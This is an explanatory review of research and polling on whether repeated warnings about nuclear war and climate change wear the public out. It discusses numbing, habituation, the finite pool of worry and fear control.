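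Other research also found people who rated the chance of nuclear war as high but felt little distress. Hamilton and colleagues, whose work Fiske reviewed, described "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, so they tried to do some good in the meantime and reported little anxiety. They also described "hedonists", who thought nuclear war highly probable but were only moderately worried, and felt the prospect justified enjoying themselves now.

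But stated probability and worry were related. In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 Americans, people who gave higher probabilities tended to be more distressed, as did people who believed citizens could reduce the danger. The second result is surprising if fear comes from helplessness, though it fits the activists. People who distanced themselves from the subject were less distressed, but people who tried to escape or avoid it were more distressed. The sample was small and unusually well educated, and the study can't show whether avoidance fails to calm people or whether frightened people are more likely to avoid the subject.

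Powell describes a larger study, by Diamond and Bachman, that bears more directly on disengagement. Using surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984, they found that what people had called nuclear anxiety was two separate, uncorrelated things. "Nuclear concern" meant worrying often about nuclear war, and it went with an interest in politics and a willingness to take part. "Nuclear despair" meant thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't survive, and it went with distrust of institutions and staying out of politics. So some teenagers stayed out of politics even though they thought nuclear war was likely.

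The activists' estimates may have been high because people who think nuclear war is likely are more inclined to become activists, and because anyone who had burned out and left the movement wouldn't have been in the activist group. Comparing groups at one moment can't separate these effects from any effect of long exposure.

### The quiet years after 1963

American concern about nuclear weapons fell sharply in the mid-1960s. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, and 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. SANE, the leading group against nuclear testing, dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. In a Gallup poll that year, 63% of respondents listed Vietnam among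 the country's most important problems and 2% listed the danger of nuclear war.

This is a fall in attention and action. The share of people who expected a world war within five years rose and fell, according to polls reported in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003). It was 76% at one point in the Korean War and 19% in August 1959, though 64% called war the most urgent problem that year. It was 53% in September 1961, after a crisis over Berlin, and 24% in April 1963. Gradual fatigue with warnings would not have produced the rise from 19% to 53% in two years.

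The missile crisis of October 1962 seems to have left people more relaxed about war. Researchers interviewed 547 residents of two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November. In the previous week 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, compared with 28% in the spring, and about 4% had done something to improve their safety. Yet 45% said events in Cuba had made war with Russia less likely, while 28% said more likely. Washington and Moscow reached a deal on 28 October, so many of these people were probably answering in relief. By April 1963, 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s.

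The calm was partly a reasonable response to a smaller danger. The two governments had stepped back from war, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But someone could just as reasonably have concluded from October 1962 that war could break out with a week's notice. Boyer points out that the arms race sped up after the treaty, and that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though now underground. He still thought the calm had "a certain rational basis", because the risk depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have.

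Boyer took Lifton's theory seriously but thought it couldn't explain the timing. Americans had been through cycles of alarm and apathy since 1945, and a numbing that the bomb always causes can't account for a change in 1963. The influence of arms manufacturers can't account for it either, because it was also strong in the years of alarm.

His own explanations were more specific. Treaties made the danger look smaller than it was. Nuclear power gave the atom a cheerful image. Strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. Most of the activists turned to Vietnam, where they could see people dying every night on television. They had changed causes, and many went on to years of marches and campus protests, so exhaustion describes them poorly.

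What Boyer called the loss of immediacy is the explanation closest to habituation. The statesman Bernard Baruch had warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions", and with the tests out of sight, little disturbed anyone. But the warnings had also become much rarer. Civil defence drills faded, film-makers lost interest and magazines ran fewer articles on nuclear weapons, so people can hardly have been worn out by hearing about them.

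One long series of surveys suggests that people didn't come to believe the danger had gone during the quiet years. Nehnevajsa reported an index of how likely Americans thought nuclear war was, which stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over the 24 years to 1987. Six surveys could easily miss a short-lived peak, and the share who called nuclear war likely or very likely rose from 28.7% in 1978 to 39.1% in 1987, even though the index changed little. Still, we would expect estimates to hold steady while attention collapsed if people had turned to other things without changing their minds.

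### The end of the Cold War

Concern about nuclear war returned in the early 1980s and fell again by the end of the decade (Schatz and Fiske, 1992). This time, people's estimates of the chance of war clearly dropped too. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, 29% did.

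Americans' declining belief in a coming nuclear war is explained more simply by changes in the world than by apocalypse fatigue. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming his country, and the number of warheads began to fall quickly. Even people who were still paying close attention to the danger had good reason to lower their estimates. The decline is also what apocalypse fatigue would predict, because it followed several years of vivid warnings in which no war came.

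If people had lowered their estimates of the risk of nuclear war because of the news, they should raise them when the news gets worse. They should take little notice of worse news if they had instead stopped believing warnings. Later polls favour the first explanation.

People also seem to have relaxed about the present without deciding that nuclear war would never happen. In January and February 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall came down, Thompson gave a questionnaire to 98 Canadian soldiers and students. The figure for the likelihood of nuclear war was 4.5% for the near future and 42.7% for the distant future, so a poll about only the next few years would have made the group look optimistic. When he asked about their concerns, 18.5% of the students mentioned nuclear war without prompting, about the same as the 18.1% that other researchers had found among American students in 1986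 and well above the 7.6% in 1965.

### From 1990 to 2026

Researchers lost interest too. Kause and colleagues found 256 articles published from 1987 to January 2024, most of them either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020, with two fairly quiet decades between. They suggest that disarmament may have made the research seem less urgent.

The existing articles are badly suited to questions about long exposure. Only 57 used samples representative of the general population, and only nine studied activists, who have lived with the subject most closely. Questionnaires asked about the likelihood of nuclear war over ten, twenty or thirty years, or a lifetime, so their answers are hard to compare. Kause and colleagues call for more studies that follow people over time.

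The best recent comparison with Fiske's figures is Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (2020). In 2018, after President Trump and Kim Jong Un had publicly compared their nuclear buttons, Lytle and Karl asked two groups of American adults (2,050 and 1,479 people) how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes. The averages were 43.7 and 44.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, between the old Pittsburgh and Chicago estimates. The most common answer was 50, which may partly mean "I don't know", and people could expect to be affected by a single attack without expecting a war. About half said they had put little or no effort into thinking about an attack and how to prepare for it.

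Older people, who had lived with the bomb longest, gave lower estimates. Lytle and Karl's model predicted 50% for an 18-year-old and 33% for an 80-year-old. But the question was about the rest of a person's life. If the 18-year-old has sixty years left, 50% works out at a little over 1% a year, and if the 80-year-old has nine years left, 33% is more than 4% a year. Few people do this arithmetic, and many would probably give a similar answer for any period, but the lower figure is still no evidence that older people had come to think the danger smaller. Older people were also less apathetic than the young, and more likely to click on links to further information when the survey offered them.

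People who used news media on more days of the week gave higher estimates of the risk. Among people under 38, more frequent users were also more apathetic, meaning that they avoided nuclear news, preferred to ignore the possibility of an attack and thought they could do little to save themselves. This resembles the despair that Diamond and Bachman found in teenagers. It is weak evidence about warnings because Lytle and Karl measured exposure to all kinds of news, and at only one point in time. In addition, people who said they followed public affairs closely gave lower estimates and were less apathetic.

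People who gave higher estimates did report stronger intentions to talk about the threat or prepare for it. But they didn't click on the links more often, which was the survey's only measure of actual behavior, and in the second sample they clicked less.

Polls since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 find that the public is still paying some attention to events. In a YouGov poll in autumn 2025, 52% of Americans said the chance of nuclear war was greater than ten years earlier, and 9% said it was smaller. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported a Politico poll from February 2026 in which a third of respondents in the United States, Canada, Britain and France thought someone would probably use nuclear weapons in combat within five years. The share expecting a world war had risen from 30% to 43% in a year in Britain, while in Germany it had slipped to 23%.

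Worry hasn't obviously worn off either. AP-NORC (2026) has asked Americans ten times since January 2019 how concerned they are about North Korea's nuclear programme. The share in the top two categories of concern has stayed between 45% and 54%, and in February 2026 it was 51%, almost the same as in the first poll. The lowest reading came in the days before the invasion of Ukraine, and a month later it was six points higher. Seven years of similar bad news about one country should have given people a good chance to get used to it. However, each poll sampled different people, and people can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" without worrying much.

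People who say they expect or fear a nuclear war may still give little thought to what they would do in one. In the YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 65% were concerned about living through one, compared with 69% in March 2022. Yet 52% had never considered what they would do if an attack came.

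## Why does feeling fade when a danger is vast or its warnings are repeated?

Psychologists have at least four explanations. People may be unable to feel much more about a billion deaths than about a million (psychophysical numbing). They may stop reacting to a warning because they have heard it so often (habituation). Other worries may push the danger out of their minds (the finite pool of worry). Or they may be so frightened, and so sure they can do nothing, that they try to reduce their fear instead of the danger (fear control). Only habituation requires repeated warnings, and only fear control can also make people say the danger is less likely.

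### A million deaths and eight billion

Slovic's explanation of numbing begins with the senses. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large relative to what is already there, so a faint light is visible in a dark room but not in a bright one. Later experiments showed that perceived intensity usually grows as a power of physical intensity, with an exponent below one. If the exponent is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

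Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, argues that feelings about human lives often follow a curve that rises steeply for the first life at risk and then flattens. He took the shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people make decisions under risk.

Suppose we score how bad a disaster feels by taking the square root of the number of deaths. A million deaths would score 1,000, and eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, would score about 89,400. The larger disaster kills 8,000 times as many people but feels only about 89 times as bad. Reducing the toll from eight billion to seven billion would save a billion people, but it would feel about as worthwhile as preventing a disaster that kills 33 million.

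The square root is only an illustration, and the true curve could be flatter or steeper. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites research on how large war death tolls seem to people, which gave an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, eight billion deaths would seem only about 18 times as large as a million. But when people saw the same tolls as deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent was 0.99, which makes the curve almost a straight line. Numbing can't be a fixed limit on what people can feel if a change of wording can remove nearly all of it.

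Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments with American students. In the first, 54 students compared aid programmes, including one that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. They liked this programme better when the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than when they lived in a camp of 250,000, though most understood that it would save the same number either way. In the second, students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% when it was large.

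In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two thirds of them required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people. The median answer in this group was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Yet when the students then saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by that number.

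Later experiments have only partly reproduced these results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the two refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The experiment with the plane gave the original result both times. The experiment that compared different programmes gave the opposite result all three times: people preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp.

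### When more victims get less help

Slovic also thinks that feeling can shrink as the number of victims grows, so that "the more who die, the less we care." This idea, called compassion fade, is a stronger claim than numbing. Under the square-root formula, eight billion deaths still feel worse than a million, but if compassion fades, they might feel less bad.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found signs that feeling fades with as few as two victims. They showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and description of either one poor child or two, and asked how much they would give. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two, and felt slightly better about giving to one. With real money, the gap was much smaller, at 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. In another experiment, participants offered less for eight unrelated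 children than for a single child, but about the same when the researchers described the same eight as a family.

Broader evidence supports the idea that people help somewhat less when there are more victims, but is less clear on whether they also feel less. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people gave less help to larger groups. People expected to feel less good about helping a large group and thought their help would achieve less, but group size had no significant effect on how much concern they felt for the victims. So some of what looks like numbness may be a loss of efficacy, the sense that one's own help makes a difference.

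Some tests have found no fading. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment on donations to sick children. Their 2,003 American participants were as willing to give to a group of eight as to one child. Vuković (2025), summarising research for charities, reports that a single beneficiary works best when donors see only one appeal, but groups of five or six tend to raise more when donors compare several appeals.

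Compassion for strangers is different from fear of a danger that might kill you. Västfjäll and colleagues found that warm feelings declined as the number of children rose, while unpleasant feelings stayed level or tended to increase. If worry about a catastrophe behaves like those unpleasant feelings, compassion fade gives no reason to expect people to worry less as the number of potential victims rises.

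Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, measured people's fear as they imagined a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake killing 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their own town within a week. Fear was higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The researchers asked other people how many deaths would make them as afraid as they could be, and the median answer was 100.

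The flat line between 100 and 1,000 deaths is surprising because a disease that kills 1,000 people in a town is more likely to kill any particular resident than one that kills 100. People could tell the numbers apart, since they said that losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that dread peaks when the death toll is about the number of people someone knows, and they treat this as separate from psychophysical numbing. Several of the samples were small, but if fear does reach its limit at a few hundred deaths, a forecast of human extinction can't increase it further.

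Recent work suggests that the curve can be even flatter than a square root. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people living in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood projects. On average they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £23,000 to save 32. A square-root rule would have given the larger group about £75,000. In a brain scanner, participants' neural responses to headlines weakened as the number of British lives at risk rose, but their responses to possible losses of lottery credits grew with the size of the loss. The sample is very small, though, and a weaker brain response need not mean a weaker feeling.

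Slovic and Lin (2018), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, see numbing in American nuclear planning. The number of deaths that planners expected from carrying out their war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The number rose because the air force replaced its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs and kept much the same targets, though nobody had decided that the extra deaths were necessary. They contrast this with the response to a 1981 proposal that the president should have to kill one person, who carried the launch code near their heart, before ordering a nuclear attack. One objection was that it would mean "the taking of an innocent life".

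The contrast is striking, but it doesn't separate numbing from other causes. The volunteer would be an innocent person standing in front of the president, while the millions would be distant citizens of an enemy country. Slovic and Lin also write at length about hatred and dehumanisation in war. The planners may also have been following routine, with no particular feeling about the figures.

Psychophysical numbing is a poor explanation of long-term disengagement because it doesn't take time to develop. It could keep someone from ever worrying or doing much, but it can't by itself calm someone who is already frightened. It also doesn't explain why anyone would change the probability they state, because it depends on the number of deaths, not on how likely they are.

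The square-root formula suggests that campaigners have little to gain from more extreme forecasts, since raising the predicted toll from one billion deaths to eight billion would make it feel less than three times as bad.

A rival theory of the curve gives experience a larger role. Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, argues that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so differences between small tolls are more noticeable than differences between large ones. On this theory, a medium-sized disaster should cause less shock in a country that is used to mass deaths. Someone who reads about extinction every week might come to find a million deaths unremarkable. But the theory is about death tolls people observe, and forecasts of deaths may not have the same effect.

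### Hearing the same warning ten times

Habituation is the most direct link between repetition and loss of fear. Suppose a first warning about nuclear war frightens Ruth, the imaginary campaigner, at a level of 100, and each repetition frightens her 80% as much as the one before. Her fear after n repetitions is then 100 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11 after ten. Her estimate of the chance of war isn't part of this calculation, so it could stay at 30% throughout.

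The 80% is an invented figure, and the simple version leaves out recovery. Suppose that between warnings Ruth regains half of the fear she has lost. Her response then settles at about 83 instead of falling close to zero. If she regains only a tenth, it settles at about 36. An annual Hiroshima Day speech might therefore keep moving her for decades, while a daily stream of alarming posts wears off within weeks.

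In the standard account of habituation by Rankin and colleagues, responses to weak stimuli also wear off faster than responses to strong ones, and very intense stimuli may cause no loss of response at all. A person who has habituated to one stimulus may still react to a different one. So Ruth might skim her hundredth article about warheads and still be badly frightened by a real missile alert.

Habituation is easy to confuse with learning that a warning is false. If a siren sounds every week and no planes come, people may stop flinching because they are used to the noise, or because they have concluded that the siren doesn't predict an air raid. The second process resembles extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal once the event it predicted stops following it. Unlike habituation, this process should lower people's stated estimates of how likely a raid is.

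For a rare catastrophe, uneventful years are weak evidence that the warnings were false. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and that it has no chance at all. Ten years without nuclear war would be certain if there were no risk, and about 90% likely if the risk were 1% a year. After those ten years, the chance she gives to the risk being real should fall only from 50% to about 47%, so dismissing the danger altogether would be an overreaction.

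Even if habituation lowers attention, it doesn't necessarily stop people from acting, because those who act from duty or routine don't need to be startled. Lifton's reactions to survivors' stories weakened within days, but he kept interviewing for months.

### Limited worry and limited attention

People may also worry less about one danger because another has arrived. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for the rest. Under this hypothesis, a recession or war would make people worry less about climate change even if its dangers stayed the same.

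Some early evidence came from the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change declined. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites previous research which found that people expressed this lower concern as doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. If the recession caused that doubt, competition between worries could affect beliefs as well as feelings. But a recession lasts for months or years, and many other things can change people's minds about the climate in that time.

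COVID-19 was a better test because it was sudden and enormous. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of their four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People were also slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

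Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Tweets mentioning "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, so they can't have crowded out the others by volume alone. But lockdown had also ended most mass protests, which gave people less climate news to tweet about.

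Evensen and colleagues asked about seriousness and belief, and say future research should measure feelings more directly. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) did ask about worry, in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier presentation, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, reported the same pattern for terrorism, which has much less to do with a pandemic. Worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change tended to go together, only partly because people saw the two as related.

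Other evidence is mixed. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which people worried less about climate change during armed conflicts. An Austrian survey from May 2020, *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice*, found that people were least willing to make sacrifices for the environment if they were either very worried about the pandemic's economic effects or not worried about them at all. A finite pool of worry could explain the first group but not the second, since people with no economic worries should have had the most concern to spare.

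Attention is plausibly scarcer than worry, because time spent reading about one danger can't be spent reading about another, whereas a person can be worried about both without thinking about either. A survey question about climate change brings the worry to mind, so someone who has hardly thought about the climate for three months might still truthfully tell an interviewer that she is very worried about it. The pandemic may have made people worry about the climate less often without making them any less worried when asked.

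Because attention is limited, people can turn from one danger to another without being tired of the first, as the activists who left the nuclear movement to focus on the Vietnam War seem to have done. If competition between dangers is the only problem, attention should return when the rival danger passes, although a pandemic, a war and rising prices could follow each other closely enough to keep attention elsewhere for years.

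### Getting rid of the fear instead of the danger

Unlike numbness, fear control starts with a person who is very frightened. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. It builds on Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action works and whether she is capable of it. When she thinks she can protect herself, she tries to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. When the threat seems greater than her ability to deal with it, she tries to control her fear instead,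 and may avoid the subject, deny that the danger applies to her, or get angry with whoever is trying to scare her.

Denial can lower people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. People are afraid partly because they think the harm is likely, so someone who can't reduce the danger can still reduce her fear by deciding that it probably won't happen. Suppose Ruth reads that arms control talks have collapsed. She can't sleep, and she no longer believes that petitions make any difference. After some weeks she tells herself that no leader would be stupid enough to start a nuclear war. When a pollster calls, she puts the chance at 10% instead of the 30% she would have given before, though she has learned nothing reassuring. Anger could have the same result if she decided that campaigners exaggerate the danger to raise money. If she only avoided the subject, her estimate would still be 30%.

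This makes fear control hard to detect in a single survey. By the time Ruth answers the pollster, she is calm and thinks war is unlikely, just like someone the warnings never frightened. Researchers would need to question her before the bad news, soon after it and some weeks later. If denial had been protecting her from fear, giving her something effective to do might raise her estimate of the chance of war again. Doing so would also test Sandman and Valenti's theory.

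The Cold War surveys suggest that denial of this kind was not the usual response to nuclear weapons. Most Americans thought that ordinary citizens couldn't prevent a nuclear war, and Witte's model predicts fear control under that condition. Yet they put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third to a half. They may well have avoided the subject, but on average they didn't protect themselves by calling war improbable.

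Experiments support parts of the model. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones and changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing way to avoid the harm. Strong appeals without one produced the most defensive responses. But strong appeals also generally made people see the danger as more severe and themselves as more vulnerable to it. If fear did lead people to deny the risk, too few did so, or too slowly, to reverse this average effect.

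Researchers still disagree about how well frightening messages work. The largest analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation in the intended direction, a fairly small effect. Appeals worked better when they included a statement about how people could protect themselves, but they had some effect without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

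Two years earlier, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people actually did. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018, they and other colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the belief in fear appeals rests on studies that can't properly test the theory.

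Peters and his colleagues have the better argument about behaviour, because intending to do something is much easier than doing it. However, six experiments are a weak basis for a general rule, and a threat that has no effect at low efficacy is different from one that backfires. Tannenbaum's result doesn't rule out fear control either. A smoking message without advice still reaches people who know they could quit, so omitting the advice doesn't make them feel helpless.

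People might have good reason to feel helpless about a global catastrophe. Nobody can prevent a nuclear war the way a smoker can give up cigarettes, and dire messages about the climate raise the same difficulty. Experiments on fear appeals mostly concern health risks that individuals can reduce, and they usually measure reactions to a single message soon after people receive it, so they provide the least evidence about people who spend years afraid of something they can't control.

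The table gives each mechanism's predictions for a person who hears warnings for years while the evidence of danger stays the same.

| Mechanism | Stated probability | Worry | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychophysical numbing | No change | Too low for the number of lives at risk, from the start | Too low for the number of lives at risk, from the start |
| Habituation | No change | Falls with repetition and recovers after a break | Attention probably falls; action may continue |
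| Finite pool of worry | No change in the basic hypothesis | Falls when a rival threat appears, though COVID-19 studies mostly found no fall | Attention falls when a rival threat appears, as it did during COVID-19 |
| Fear control (high threat, low efficacy) | Falls if the person denies the danger; no change if she only avoids the subject | Rises at first, then falls if the defence works | Falls |

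## Did apocalyptic climate messages wear the public out?

Apocalyptic climate messages probably didn't wear the public out, or not for long. Americans' belief in global warming fell steeply in the late 2000s, after several years of prominent warnings, but it recovered over the following decade while the warnings continued. Since about 2021 Americans have heard and talked about the climate much less, yet most still believe the world is warming and worry about it. In experiments, frightening messages seldom make people doubt the science, though they may discourage effort.

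### Doubting the science or tiring of the subject

In their 2009 essay, Nordhaus and Shellenberger blamed the fall in belief partly on the warnings. Fewer Americans thought the world was warming, and the share who thought humans were causing it had dropped from 47% to 36% in eighteen months. Climate change is distant and hard to picture, they argued, so most people feel little threat. Campaigners respond with more dire forecasts and call for big changes to the way people live. But many people need to see the existing social order as fair and legitimate, a tendency psychologists call system justification. People who hear that climate science requires them to give up their way of life can defend it by deciding that the science is wrong. Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought such people were partly right, because some prominent campaigners had made claims that went well beyond the scientific consensus.

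By this explanation, a person could reject the science the first time she heard a dire forecast, before she had time to tire of warnings, so "apocalypse backlash" would have been a better name than "apocalypse fatigue".

Other writers did mean weariness. Science's *Amid Worrisome Signs of Warming, ‘Climate Fatigue’ Sets In* (2009), a news feature published in the same month as the essay's reprint, reported a worry that a "drumbeat of dire warnings" was helping to erode public concern. The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes popularized "apocalypse fatigue" in a 2017 TED talk. He used the term for habituation, in which people become numb to disaster stories after decades of hearing them and avoid the subject. Doom is one of five psychological barriers he lists, along with distance, dissonance, denial and identity. In The Climate Book's *Overcoming Climate Apathy*, he advises offering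 people three opportunities or actions for every threat.

Nordhaus later put more weight on effects other than disbelief. In *Did Exxon Make It Rain Today?*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, he argued that catastrophic messages had polarised the public and caused "paralyzing fatalism and anxiety". Fatalists accept the warnings, so their problem is almost the reverse of the disbelief he described in 2009.

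### Two small experiments

The best-known experimental support for the claim about belief comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Climate campaigns often present the main victims as children, who did nothing to cause the problem. People who strongly believe in a just world might therefore protect that belief by doubting that the world is warming.

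In the first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article about global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students who held this belief weakly did not show this pattern.

Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, for which researchers recruited 45 volunteers through the classified advertising site Craigslist. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences suggesting that it often won't. Everyone then watched two campaign videos. One showed a train speeding towards a small girl, and the other showed anxious children imitating a ticking clock while describing the devastation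 to come. Afterwards, the volunteers who had read that justice prevails were 29% more sceptical about warming than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

These large-sounding percentages are differences in scores on short rating scales. On the six-point scepticism scale, 1 meant that the evidence for warming was very solid and 6 that it was not at all solid. If one group averaged 2.0, a score 29% higher would be about 2.6, which is still on the believing side. Because everyone watched the videos, the 29% is the difference between people in two frames of mind, not between viewers and non-viewers.

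The samples were also very small, as a critic at ThinkProgress complained at the time. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in Tannenbaum's analysis, and a study with about 22 people in each group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in six. When a study this small does find an effect, it usually overstates the effect's size.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they called the original studies underpowered, noted that public opinion had changed since, and proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 people. The paper reports no results, so the original finding remains plausible but weakly supported.

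In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier to take part in activism, the opposite of what Nordhaus and Shellenberger would expect. But when Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, using the same materials and a similar sample, they found neither effect, according to the abstract quoted in FORRT's replication database entry *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*. One frightening message may have little effect in either direction.

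### The fall and the recovery

Belief in global warming did fall, as different pollsters found, but the cause is disputed. The Nation's *Climate Fog* (2009) reported that in a Washington Post/ABC poll, the share of Americans who thought warming was happening fell eight points in a year.

Andrew Kohut, who ran the Pew survey, mostly blamed the economy. On this view, the recession displaced concern about the climate, in line with the idea of a finite pool of worry. The New Republic's *The Ungreening of America* used Gallup polls to show how much priorities can change. In 2000, 70% of Americans said the environment should come before economic growth, and 23% put growth first. After the downturn of the early 2000s, the gap had narrowed to 47% against 42%, and in March 2009 a majority put the economy first for the first time.

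The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal made the most thorough case for this explanation in *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012). They examined more than thirty years of opinion data and concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the fall in concern. Opinion in Europe, which American party politics could hardly have driven, also supported this conclusion. Scruggs and Benegal predicted that belief would rebound once the job market improved, and it did.

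Nordhaus and Shellenberger objected to the economic explanation because belief in warming had already fallen from 79% in July 2006 to 71% in April 2008, before the financial crisis. That drop was about a third of the total fall. The share who told Gallup that the news exaggerated global warming had also risen, from 30% in March 2006 to 35% two years later. The objection is reasonable, but the American recession officially began in December 2007, so the early decline partly overlaps with it. The recession could also still explain the later part of the fall, which was larger and faster.

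The influence of politicians is the other main proposed explanation. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern from 2002 to 2010. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect, and efforts to inform the public about the science had very little. In ENN's *U.S. Public Still Unconvinced on Climate Change*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap similarly blamed a "constant barrage" of climate change denial.

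Brulle and his colleagues also found that concern was higher when the media covered climate change more, though politics and the economy largely drove the coverage. If hearing about the climate wore people out, more coverage should eventually have gone with less concern. Their study doesn't test apocalypse fatigue directly, because they counted stories but didn't measure how frightening the stories were.

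The fatigue hypothesis has a harder time explaining the change in opinion after 2010. The share of Americans who told Gallup that warnings about global warming were exaggerated reached a record 48% in 2010 and was still above 40% four years later, according to Roll Call's *Most Consider Global Warming Accounts are Exaggerated* (2014). By March 2026 it was 32%, the lowest since 2006. The share who worry "a great deal" about global warming rose from 25% in 2011 to 46% in 2020 and was 44% in 2026, as Jones (2026) reports in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* for Gallup.

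Campaigners' messages did not become more hopeful during those years. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement named for the threat of extinction, began in 2018, and Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted its audience to panic. If dire warnings had caused the earlier fall in belief, belief should have fallen again in this decade. Perhaps it would have risen even more with gentler warnings, but nobody can check that with polls.

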